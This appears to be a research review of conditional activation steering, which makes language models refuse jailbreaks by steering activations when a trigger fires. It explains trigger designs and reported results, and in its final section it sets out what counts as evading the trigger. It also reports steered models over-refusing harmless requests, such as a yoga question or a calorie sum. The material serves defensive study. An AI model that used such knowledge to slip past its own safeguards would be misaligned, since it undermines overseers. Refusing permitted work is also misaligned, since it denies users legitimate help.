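# Evading the harmfulness trigger in conditional activation steering defenses

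## Refusal directions, steering and the reason for a trigger

Conditional activation steering is a way to make a language model refuse harmful requests by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A small classifier, the trigger, uses these activations to score each incoming prompt. If the score passes a threshold, the defense adds a vector to the activations that pushes the model toward refusing. Otherwise the model runs as usual. The method needs no retraining and, when it works, leaves ordinary requests alone. Its weakness is that it adds no protection against a harmful request that fails to set off the trigger. How easily that happens depends largely on what the trigger measures and how close that is to the model's own mechanism for refusing.

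### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last token's activation at the final layer, and repeats the process for every token it writes.

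Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a harmful request reworded or framed so that the model answers it, even though the model would refuse the plain version. Role-play and fictional framing are common methods. Safety steering is meant to restore the refusal that the jailbreak suppressed.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a surprisingly simple handle on refusal. They ran each of 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in size, on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. They recorded the activations at the few formatting tokens that stand between the user's instruction and the model's reply. At each layer, and at each of those token positions, they took an average over each set and subtracted:

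r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Suppose activations had only two entries, with a harmful mean of (3, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). Their difference r is then (2, 0), because the two kinds of prompt differ, on average, only in the first entry. The real calculation yields one candidate vector for each pair of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tried the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that best induced refusal when added and best prevented refusal when removed. That vector gives the refusal direction.

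Adding the refusal direction r to the activations of harmless prompts made the models refuse them. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not help because yoga might be dangerous. When the component along r was removed at every layer, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them.

Later work has amended the idea of a single refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Steering along any of the 11 raised refusal in much the same way, and the choice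 of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. The single refusal direction is therefore one convenient choice among several.

Later work still finds the refusal direction by subtracting means, but the prompts being averaged vary. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) and *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compare prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. The two methods group prompts the same way only if the model refuses all the harmful prompts and no others, which is not the case when a jailbreak succeeds.

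### Steering and its strength

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector (for safety, the refusal direction), and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes toward refusal and a negative α toward compliance. Steering usually adds αv at every token of the prompt and the reply.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces how the added vector affects later layers. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, determines which earlier tokens to draw on and what to copy from them. Holding the first of these at its unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% across three model families, so the vector works mainly by changing what attention copies rather than which tokens it copies from.

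Steering has no effect when α is too small and makes the text incoherent when α is too large. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derived this pattern for a simplified model and checked it on eleven language models. As α grows, the probability of most next tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and tokens unrelated to the steered concept peak earlier than related ones. Between these extremes, there is a usable range of α where the model favors the intended concept and its choice of words has not yet collapsed onto a few tokens. The peaks shift from prompt to prompt, so a single α will not suit every input equally well.

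The range of α that works can be narrow. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested a range of values on Mistral-7B under prefix injection, a jailbreak that forces a compliant opening on the reply. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer was 97% without steering, 98% at α = 0.5, 39% at 1.5, 15% at 2 (the lowest), 78% at 3 and 87% at 4. Broken text explains part of the rebound, since a judge can mistake gibberish for compliance, and only 40% of the replies at α = 4 passed a test for repetition. But 89% passed at α = 3, and most of the increase in harmful answers there came in readable prose, which suggests that steering too strongly toward refusal can undo it.

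A value of α tuned on one model means little on another. Joad and colleagues needed α = 100 on Gemma-2-9B to get about the same effect as α = 2.5 on Llama-3-8B.

### How to score a trigger and a defense

The trigger in these defenses is often a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations from labeled prompts. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability of harm. A probe might return 0.93 for a request to write malware and 0.12 for a request for a bread recipe. If the threshold for steering is 0.5, the malware request triggers steering and the bread recipe does not.

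The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer despite the defense. Papers differ on what they count. Cheng and colleagues count every completion that gets past refusal, while Bosco and Srinivasan use Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to classify unsafe text, to judge whether the answer is harmful. They also had two people label a sample of answers without seeing the classifier's verdicts. The classifier matched the labels both people agreed on for 94.8% of 97 answers. In the other five cases, it called a safe answer harmful, so Bosco and Srinivasan's attack success rates are more likely too high than too low.

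Two further measures concern harmless requests. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs on which the trigger fires. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request for any reason, as with the yoga question. A model may refuse a harmless prompt when the trigger hasn't fired, and a false alarm does not always end in a refusal. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts that are difficult for models, Bosco and Srinivasan's trigger had a false-alarm rate of 21%. The model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, refused 32.5% of these prompts without any defense and 46.3% with the defense running.

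### What steering every prompt costs

The simplest defense would steer every prompt without a trigger, but the refusal vector also pushes harmless prompts toward refusal. Sheng and colleagues judge always-on steering infeasible for real-world use for that reason. They describe two common remedies. One refines the vector until it affects only malicious prompts, while still applying it to all of them. The other, conditional steering, applies the vector only when a prompt looks malicious.

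Joad and colleagues' results count against relying on the first remedy. On Gemma-2-9B, with a direction drawn from general safety refusals, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 95% at α = 10 to 100% at α = 60, while refusal of harmless prompts rose from 25% to 99%. The other ten directions gave similar results, though with some of them refusal rose a little more slowly. The starting levels are uncertain, because the test set contained many harmless prompts that the unsteered model had refused, and the stated unsteered rate of 50% is hard to reconcile with 25% under mild steering, but the rise is clear. The directions were plain differences of means, and a carefully refined vector might do better, but these results don't suggest that picking another refusal direction would make steering much more selective.

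Bosco and Srinivasan measured the benefit of using a trigger. Their main test model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, passes information between tokens through a running internal state, whereas most language models use attention. They trained a linear probe as the trigger and computed the steering vector separately, as a difference of means. The probe scored each prompt once, and if the score was above 0.5, they steered the whole reply at eight of the model's layers. For comparison, they applied the same steering to every prompt without the probe. Each jailbreak test used 200 harmful requests, and the over-refusal test used 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests worded to sound dangerous.

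| Defense on Falcon-Mamba-7B | Attack success, prefix injection | Attack success, persona role-play | Attack success, fictional framing | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Always-on steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Same steering behind a trigger | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

With always-on steering, the model refused 86.0% of the harmless prompts. With the same steering only when the trigger fired, it refused 12.0%, the same as the undefended model, and the defense stopped as many attacks as always-on steering. This happened because the trigger fired on the harmful prompts, so the model did the same computation on them in both set-ups, and did not fire on the harmless ones, so the model ran unmodified.

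The same gap appeared on other models. Always-on steering raised over-refusal to 87.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and 69.0% on Mistral-7B, compared with 10.0% and 11.0% with a trigger. On Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with the kind of layer used in Falcon-Mamba, steering every prompt at the attention outputs made the model refuse 99.0% of harmless requests, so a low attack success rate would mean very little.

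The 12.0% figure makes the trigger look somewhat better than it is, because the harmless prompts came from the same kind of data that Bosco and Srinivasan used to train the probe. The 21% false-alarm rate on OR-Bench-hard is a better guide to unfamiliar prompts. The trigger seems to do little harm on everyday material. It never fired on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the model's accuracy stayed at 47.8%.

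The attack success rates need a larger correction. Bosco and Srinivasan measured them on replies of 64 tokens, which is a few sentences. When they let the replies run to 256 tokens, attack success with the trigger in place rose to 17.5% for prefix injection and 55.0% for persona role-play, and most replies no longer passed the coherence test. At that length, no value of α they tried both blocked the attacks and kept the text coherent. Over-refusal stayed at the undefended rate.

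The trigger scores the prompt before the reply begins, so the reply's length does not affect it. Bosco and Srinivasan also tried sending a fixed refusal message instead of steering whenever the same probe fired, a method called detect-then-refuse. In short replies, no attack succeeded against either method, and over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard was 47.5% with detect-then-refuse and 46.3% with steering.

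A conditional defense has no comparable backup when its trigger misses a harmful prompt. Steering never starts, and the request reaches the undefended model, which gave harmful answers 98.0% of the time under prefix injection. Always-on steering acts on harmful prompts whether or not anything has recognized them as harmful, and the defender gives up that protection to reduce over-refusal from 86.0% to 12.0%. A conditional defense can therefore be no safer than its trigger is reliable at firing on harmful prompts, including those written to evade it. Bosco and Srinivasan accept this limit in their own design, which they describe as "bounded by its detector".

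## How conditional steering decides when to act

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi et al., 2024) introduced CAST, the usual baseline for conditional defenses. CAST stores two vectors for each layer, a condition vector c and a refusal vector v. It compares the prompt's activation with c and adds v if the result falls on the specified side of a threshold. Other methods use a different trigger score, and some have no on/off switch and instead vary the steering strength with the input.

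### Where CAST gets its two vectors

Lee and colleagues built the two vectors from different examples. For the condition vector, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of the 45 categories in Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. They paired each one with an instruction from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks. Then they ran the prompts through the model being steered and averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens, which gave one vector per prompt at each layer.

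The refusal vector comes from 10,000 pairs, made by attaching typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant reply ("Sure! Let me") to 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions. For this vector, the averaging covers only the tokens of the opening. Because the instructions are ordinary, the refusal vector reflects a difference between replies, while the condition vector reflects a difference between requests.

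Lee and colleagues turned the pairs into a vector by subtracting the overall mean at each layer and taking the first principal component, the direction along which the centered activations vary most. If harmful and harmless prompts form two well-separated clusters, that direction runs roughly from one cluster to the other, much like the difference of means that Arditi and colleagues used. But principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so anything that varies more than harmfulness could determine the condition vector instead. Prompt length is one candidate, since Lee and colleagues note that averaging over all tokens could introduce a length bias.

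### The trigger score is an angle

The steering rule in CAST is

h′ = h + f(s) · α · v, where s = cos(h, proj_c h)

The projection proj_c h = (c·h / c·c) c is the part of the activation h that lies along c. The score s is the cosine similarity between h and this projection. The step function f equals 1 when s is above the threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so the method adds the refusal vector at full strength or not at all.

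The projection turns out to cancel. Write k for the number c·h / c·c, so that proj_c h = kc. Since k and c·h always have the same sign,

s = k(c·h) / (|h| |k| |c|) = |c·h| / (|h| |c|) = |cos(h, c)|

The score is the absolute cosine similarity between the activation h and the condition vector c, which equals the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the score is 3/5 = 0.6, so the trigger fires at a threshold of 0.5. For h = (1, 4), the score is about 0.24 and the trigger does not fire.

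The score doesn't depend on the activation's length or on the sign of its component along the condition vector c, since (6, 8) and (−3, 4) also score 0.6. It therefore measures only the angle between the activation and the line along c.

In practice, Lee and colleagues pass the projection through tanh, which squeezes every number into the range −1 to 1, because they found that this made the trigger's behavior more predictable. In the example this doesn't change the score, because the projection has only one nonzero entry. With c = (2, 1) instead, the projection of (3, 4) is (4, 2), tanh turns it into roughly (1.00, 0.96), and the score rises from 0.89 to 0.99. The change is this large only because the entries are large. In a real model the projection is spread over thousands of entries, most of them probably small, and tanh hardly changes small numbers, so the absolute cosine should be a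 good approximation of the score.

### Why some triggers fire on low scores

A search tries combinations of the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, which accounts for both the share of harmful prompts that set off the trigger and the share of triggering prompts that are harmful. Lee and colleagues ran the search on the same prompts that produced the condition vector.

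The direction of the comparison matters because harmful prompts do not always score higher. On Hermes 2 Pro, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, the search selected layer 7 and a trigger that fires when the score is *below* 0.048. Across the seven models in the main experiment, the trigger fires below the threshold on three and above it on four. Useful thresholds also varied, lying between 0 and 0.1 on Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition on Zephyr, another open chat model.

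A low score can signal harm because Lee and colleagues subtract the mean when they compute c but not when they score a prompt. Suppose harmless prompts have activations near (0.8, 10) and harmful ones near (0.2, 10). Subtracting the mean removes the large second entry, which both groups share, and leaves a difference only along c = (1, 0). The trigger scores the raw activation, which still includes the 10, so harmless prompts score about 0.08 and harmful ones about 0.02. The best rule is then to fire on scores below 0.05.

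Because the score ignores sign, such a trigger fires only on a narrow band of activations that are nearly perpendicular to c. An activation of (−0.8, 10) is even further from the harmless prompts than the typical harmful one, but it scores 0.08 and the trigger does not fire. A linear probe avoids this problem because its score keeps rising in one direction.

### CAST on plain harmful requests

The main test used 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Lee and colleagues compared each model without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with CAST.

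| Model | Harmful refused: none | Always-on | CAST | Harmless refused: none | Always-on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
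| OLMo 7B | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

With CAST, models answered nearly all the harmless prompts and still refused most of the harmful prompts they refused under always-on steering. The harmful prompts were not written to evade the trigger, but it missed some of them. On Hermes 2 Pro, always-on steering led to 441 refusals of the 450 harmful prompts and CAST to 375. The two methods should give the same result wherever the trigger fires, so it must have failed to fire on at least 66 prompts, about one in seven. On NeuralDaredevil, the same calculation gives at least 71 misses.

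Two features of the test make the results look better than they would in use. The training prompts were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench questions, and the test prompts were Sorry-Bench questions, so the trigger was tested on prompts very similar to those it was trained on. Lee and colleagues also counted refusals generously. A reply counted if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "harm", "illegal" and "consequences", so a reply that gave harmful instructions along with a warning would have counted as a refusal. They used the same method throughout, so this affects the absolute refusal rates more than the improvement over the unsteered model.

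Lee and colleagues showed that the trigger can separate plain harmful requests from everyday tasks, but they did not test it on jailbreaks.

### CAST on jailbreaks

The evidence on jailbreaks comes from papers that used CAST as a baseline for their own methods, and the results vary greatly. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, and Sheng and colleagues each tested it against seven published jailbreak methods. Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, used five newer jailbreak methods and newer models. All three papers report the defense success rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

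| Test | Model | No defense | With CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 63.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 42.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 34.1% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 80.6% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 67.3% |
| Sheng and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 73.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | Phi4-mini | 66.4% | 97.6% |
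| Luo and colleagues | Gemma3-4B | 44.0% | 98.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 44.0% | 92.2% |

Zhao's and Sheng's tests share all three models and six of the seven attacks, so their results must differ mostly because of how each group set up CAST. On Gemma-2-9B, CAST stopped 8% of attempts using AIM, a well-known role-play prompt, in Zhao's test and 91% in Sheng's. Against Cipher, which encodes the request, CAST stopped no attempts on any model in Zhao's test and between 33% and 80% in Sheng's.

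High defense success sometimes came with many false alarms. In experiments by Sheng and colleagues, all three models scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems with CAST, compared with 44% to 96% without it. They think the trigger classified mathematics as malicious. With CAST, the same models still answered 76% to 94% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, which is odd if the trigger measures harm. The condition vector may have picked up something else, such as length or format, though a uniform 0% could also mean a faulty set-up. Luo and colleagues saw the problem on one model out of three. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 84.7% to 24.7% on Gemma3-4B but barely changed on Phi4-mini. In one of their examples, the model with CAST refused a sum about calories in a bag of chips because food could cause harm.

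Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, gave CAST a separate condition for each of five harm categories on six models. With the crime condition, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.8% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. With the same method, Llama-3.2-1B refused 65.4% of harmful prompts and 48.6% of harmless ones, the same rates as with always-on steering, so the trigger apparently fired on every prompt. With the sexual content condition, Llama-3.2-3B refused only 9.8% of harmful prompts and 0.6% of harmless ones, which they attribute to the trigger failing.

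The name CAST also covers several different triggers. *PatchBench* (2026) follows the original method closely, computing the condition vector from all tokens and searching for the best F1 score. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), the CAST trigger fires when the cosine similarity to a harmless reference drops below 0.3. Bosco and Srinivasan replaced the cosine test with their own probe and changed only the steering direction. Their version of CAST had an attack success rate of 100%, but only 9.5% of the replies were coherent, because the steering ruined the text after the trigger fired.

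Except for *PatchBench*, which is a benchmark, these CAST results come from papers that propose a rival defense, and their researchers had little reason to tune CAST as carefully as their own method. CAST can probably work well against ready-made jailbreaks on a model where someone has found good settings, but a defender who copies settings from elsewhere could end up with a trigger that fires on mathematics or never fires.

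### Probes and averages as triggers

A linear probe learns from labeled prompts, so it doesn't rely on the direction of widest spread, as CAST does. Bosco and Srinivasan used such a probe as the trigger for the results in the previous section. They kept the steering vector separate from the probe because amplifying the probe's direction did not control refusal, even though that direction detected harm well.

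They also used different harmless examples for the probe and the steering vector. The probe had to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous, while the steering vector came from comparing harmful prompts with everyday Alpaca instructions. A direction that separates two groups well does not necessarily change the model's behavior, and here the same direction did not do both well.

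*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* describes a similar arrangement across seven models, in which a probe at one layer switches on a refusal vector at a later layer when the probe's score exceeds 0.3. Because the probe's layer comes first, its score is available in time to trigger steering on the same pass through the model.

Luo and colleagues changed the source of the activations. Their method, FGAS, uses the output of a layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately, before the layer adds it to the residual stream. They argue that the residual stream mixes information from earlier tokens and layers, while the feed-forward output stays closer to the subject of a request even when someone rephrases it. FGAS averages this output over the prompt's tokens, reduces it to a few dimensions and compares it with the average harmful prompt and the average harmless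 prompt:

fire if cos(x, harmful average) − cos(x, harmless average) ≥ θ

Unlike the CAST score, this difference keeps its sign. A prompt scores high if its activation points toward the harmful average and away from the harmless one, and low if it points the opposite way.

In Luo and colleagues' test, FGAS and CAST defended about equally well against jailbreaks, with average success rates of 97.4% to 98.0% for FGAS and 92.2% to 98.6% for CAST. The difference was larger on harmless prompts. Gemma3-4B kept 84.3% accuracy on GSM8K under FGAS, compared with 24.7% under CAST, and none of the three models lost more than half a percentage point on GSM8K under FGAS. FGAS's better trigger mostly reduced false alarms. The test does not show how FGAS would fare against prompts designed to evade it.

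### JBShield's two concept scores

A model will usually refuse a plainly worded harmful request without help, so such a request calls for a different response than a successful jailbreak does. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes one score for harmful content and another for the presence of a jailbreak, and its trigger fires only when both are high.

Each score has its own direction, which Zhang and colleagues call a concept. For the toxic concept, they randomly paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtracted their activations at the last token, and extracted the main direction of the differences. For the jailbreak concept, they did the same with jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones. They then found the words in the model's vocabulary closest to each direction. On Mistral-7B, the toxic concept typically matched words such as "caution" and "warning", and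 the jailbreak concept often matched "sure" and "yes". They concluded that the model still represents the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but the jailbreak adds a second signal that pushes the model to comply.

For a new prompt with activation x, the trigger computes

s_t = cos(x − average harmless activation, toxic concept)

s_j = cos(x − average harmful activation, jailbreak concept)

and fires if s_t ≥ T_t and s_j ≥ T_j. The two scores may come from different layers, and each has its own threshold. Subtracting the average first removes the shared offset that led to the low-scoring harmful prompts in CAST. If the trigger fires, the defense adds the toxic concept to the activations and subtracts the jailbreak concept. The size of each change equals the average gap between the two groups of prompts along that direction, so there is no strength to tune by hand.

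Requiring both scores to pass keeps the trigger from firing on ordinary requests that contain only one of the signals, but it also means that the trigger won't fire if either score fails. In CAST, Lee and colleagues instead combined conditions with "or", so a rule such as "hate speech or legal advice" fires if any one of its scores passes. An extra condition can only widen what an "or" rule catches and narrow what an "and" rule catches.

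Across five models and nine jailbreak methods, JBShield detected jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 0.95 and reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues needed only 30 jailbreak prompts to calibrate it, but the calibration and test prompts came from the same pool. On Mistral-7B, accuracy against PAIR, a method in which another language model rewrites the request, rose from 0.55 with 10 calibration prompts to 0.84 with 30. For real jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, accuracy fell from 0.90 with 10 prompts to 0.81 with 50. The low accuracy against PAIR with 10 prompts suggests that unfamiliar jailbreaks would be harder to detect than the average implies.

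### Steering strength that varies with the input

Zhao and colleagues propose AdaSteer, which steers every prompt instead of using a trigger. It computes the steering strength from the position of the prompt's activation along two directions. The rejection direction runs from harmful prompts the model answered to harmful prompts it refused. The harmfulness direction runs from harmful prompts the model answered to harmless prompts it answered. Because the model answered both groups in the second comparison, refusal should not affect the harmfulness direction. AdaSteer measures both positions from the average activation of the harmful prompts the model answered.

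They found that the further a jailbreak lay from the refusing side, the more steering it took to bring about a refusal. The relation was close to a straight line, so they fitted one:

λ_r = w_r · (position along the rejection direction) + b_r

With made-up values w_r = −0.5 and b_r = 1, a jailbreak at position −2 would get a strength of 2, and a prompt at position +1 would get 0.5. This rule alone would also push some harmless prompts hard toward refusal, because they too lie far from the refusing side. The defense therefore uses a second linear rule to compute a strength λ_c from each prompt's position along the harmfulness direction, and uses λ_c to push harmless prompts back toward compliance.

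For that second push, AdaSteer steers along the projection of the harmfulness direction onto the rejection direction. This projection is a multiple of the rejection direction, so every change that AdaSteer makes lies on a single line. The harmfulness measurement affects only how far and which way the activation moves along that line.

AdaSteer's average defense success was 91.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, 91.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 85.9% on Gemma-2-9B, against 63.4%, 42.0% and 34.1% for CAST in the same experiment. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the compliance rate fell from 95.0% to 91.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and rose on the other two models. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the fitted lines on a small set of jailbreaks separate from the test prompts.

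Sheng and colleagues' AlphaSteer lets the activation determine the steering vector as well as its strength. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + λΔh

Δh should be close to zero for a harmless prompt and close to the refusal vector r for a malicious one. Sheng and colleagues build a matrix that produces such a Δh in two steps. They first collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the null space, the directions in which these activations have almost no component. A matrix that responds only to these directions gives nearly zero for harmless activations like those in the sample. They then fit the rest of the matrix by regularized least squares so that it maps the activations of malicious prompts to r.

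Suppose all harmless activations lie on the horizontal axis, like (5, 0), a typical malicious one is (2, 3), and the refusal vector is (3, 0). The steering matrix must give zero for harmless activations, so its output can depend only on the second entry. The rule Δ(x, y) = (y, 0) satisfies this, giving (0, 0) for the harmless prompt and (3, 0) for the malicious one. A malicious prompt at (2, 1) gets (1, 0), a third of the intended steering. One at (2, 0) gets none, because its activation is also on the horizontal axis. This method has no threshold, but a harmful request can still go unsteered if its activation stays within the space that harmless prompts occupy.

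In Sheng and colleagues' tests, defense success averaged between 91.9% and 98.2%. The models' average score on four tests of ordinary ability, including the mathematics problems on which CAST scored zero, stayed within two percentage points of the undefended level. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, object that the matrix has too many parameters to fit reliably from little data. For activations with 4,096 entries, a full matrix has almost 17 million parameters per layer.

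### Hard and graded triggers, and when they act

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' own method, DSAS, falls between CAST and AlphaSteer. It keeps a separate trigger, but the trigger's output is a number g between 0 and 1 from a logistic classifier at each layer. DSAS mixes the original activation with the steered one in proportion to g. For ordinary steering, which adds a vector, this simplifies to

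h′ = h + g(h) · α · v

A value of 0.9 adds 90% of the usual vector. CAST uses the same formula but allows only 0 and 1. Triggers like CAST's are called hard triggers, and triggers that can take values in between are called graded.

| Method | What decides the steering | Hard or graded | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Angle to a condition vector | Hard | Once, on the prompt |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Linear probe | Hard | Once, on the prompt |
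| FGAS | Similarity to harmful and harmless averages | Hard | Once, on the prompt |
| JBShield | Two concept scores, both above threshold | Hard | Once, on the prompt |
| AdaSteer | Position along two directions | Graded | Once, on the prompt |
| AlphaSteer | Learned matrix | Graded | For each activation it steers |
| DSAS | Logistic classifier at each layer | Graded | At every token |

With a hard trigger, a small change in the score near the threshold can switch the whole defense on or off. A graded trigger instead applies partial steering to a prompt with a middling score. How much this protects the model depends on how refusal responds to partial strength. On Qwen3-8B, Luo and colleagues found that a steering strength of 0.5 was enough against one jailbreak method, CodeChameleon, while another, LogiBreak, required a strength of at least 1. If full strength were 1, a graded trigger that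 returned 0.5 would stop the first method but be too weak against the second. A graded trigger can therefore still have a threshold in practice, because the model may refuse only once the steering is strong enough.

DSAS always steers a little, even on harmless inputs, because a logistic classifier never returns exactly zero. Where a layer's classifier is poor, its output should stay near 0.5, which would apply about half of the steering to every input. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest skipping layers whose classifier falls below a set accuracy. They tested DSAS mainly on reducing toxic language, so their results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. *GAPS* (2026) extends the idea to individual entries of the activation. One part of its trigger steers an entry only when that entry's current value is more typical of the unwanted concept than of the wanted one.

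In Lee and colleagues' own account, CAST checks whether to act only during the first full pass through the model, when the model processes the prompt. If the trigger fires then, CAST adds the refusal vector in every later pass; otherwise, nothing in the answer can trigger it. *GAPS* instead classes CAST among methods that decide at every token, which does not match this account.

Bosco and Srinivasan decided against checking at every token because the tokens a model writes after a harmful prompt also score as harmful, even when they belong to a refusal. The trigger would fire repeatedly and push all the text toward refusal. DSAS checks every token, but its graded output may reduce this problem. Once steering in earlier layers has moved an activation away from the unwanted region, the classifiers in later layers return lower values, so those layers steer less.

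Checking the answer as the model writes it can catch a harmful request that the trigger missed, because the answer itself can reveal the harm. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* checks both the prompt and the answer. One probe scores the prompt and switches on steering. A second scores the response during generation and can stop it. Stopping avoids the drift that worried Bosco and Srinivasan, since there is no later text for a repeated trigger to distort, but the user may already have received part of the answer.

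## What counts as evading the trigger

A harmful prompt evades a conditional defense if it both gets a trigger score that leaves steering off and draws a useful harmful answer from the unsteered model. Steering usually stays off when the score is below the threshold, but the CAST trigger on Hermes 2 Pro fires on low scores, so a prompt would have to score above the threshold to evade it.

Counting every prompt on which the trigger does not fire would overstate evasion. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) makes the same point about detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, such as an email. Biswas argues that a missed attack is only a disagreement with a label until someone shows that the attack works on a model. Biswas therefore ran the injections on two open models and checked whether the models followed the hidden instruction. Biswas also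 ran the same kinds of document without injections, measured how often the models behaved that way anyway, and subtracted that rate.

Measuring evasion also requires a test of whether a reply is "useful". Bosco and Srinivasan had two raters judge whether each reply gave meaningful assistance toward the harmful request. The raters labeled refusal and coherence separately, because a reply can open with an apology and then help, or avoid refusing and still be gibberish. The automated judge closely matched the raters, but only replies by Falcon-Mamba-7B were used for that comparison. In one test on another model, RWKV-6, the judge counted 32.3% of replies as harmful, while the raters counted 5.9%. The raters labeled only 17 replies from that test, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an automated judge can overstate evasion several times over.

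### Four cases

| Case | Trigger | Outcome | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses by itself | Silent | The unsteered model refuses | No |
| Steering fails | Fires | The steered model gives a harmful answer | No |
| The request has become harmless | Silent | The unsteered model answers a harmless question | No |
| Evasion | Silent | The unsteered model gives a useful harmful answer | Yes |

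**The model refuses by itself.** Bosco and Srinivasan's trigger for RWKV-6 fired on every plain harmful prompt in their test, but on none of the same prompts wrapped in a well-known role-play jailbreak. The unsteered model gave harmful answers to only 19% of the wrapped prompts, so evasion succeeded about one time in five even though the trigger missed every prompt. Without any defense, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.5% of 200 role-play prompts, so a trigger that missed all of them would have let through one harmful answer.

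The defense can fail even when the trigger fires, because steering may not make the model refuse. On Codestral-Mamba-7B, a model for writing code, Bosco and Srinivasan's trigger fired on every jailbroken prompt they tried, but no amount of steering that left the text coherent made the model refuse. They explain that the model has had little safety training and rarely refuses, so there is little refusal behavior to amplify.

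Steering can also produce a reply that starts as a refusal and then complies. Under role-play on Falcon-Mamba-7B, 169 of 200 steered replies opened with a disclaimer typical of a refusal, compared with 13 without steering, but 28 of the 169 went on to comply. These harmful answers got past the defense even though the trigger fired, so a better trigger would not have prevented them.

**The request has become harmless.** Someone might reword a request for malware into a question about how antivirus programs recognize malware. The trigger correctly stays off, and the model answers. A test that labels every reworded prompt as harmful would wrongly count this as an evasion. Biswas avoided a similar mistake by dropping injected instructions to do things like recommend a book or summarize a report, because a detector is arguably right to give them a low score.

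Evasion has no sharp boundary, because a reworded request can keep only part of its harm and the answer can be only partly useful. The practical test is whether the answer helps with the original request, whatever the new wording asks for.

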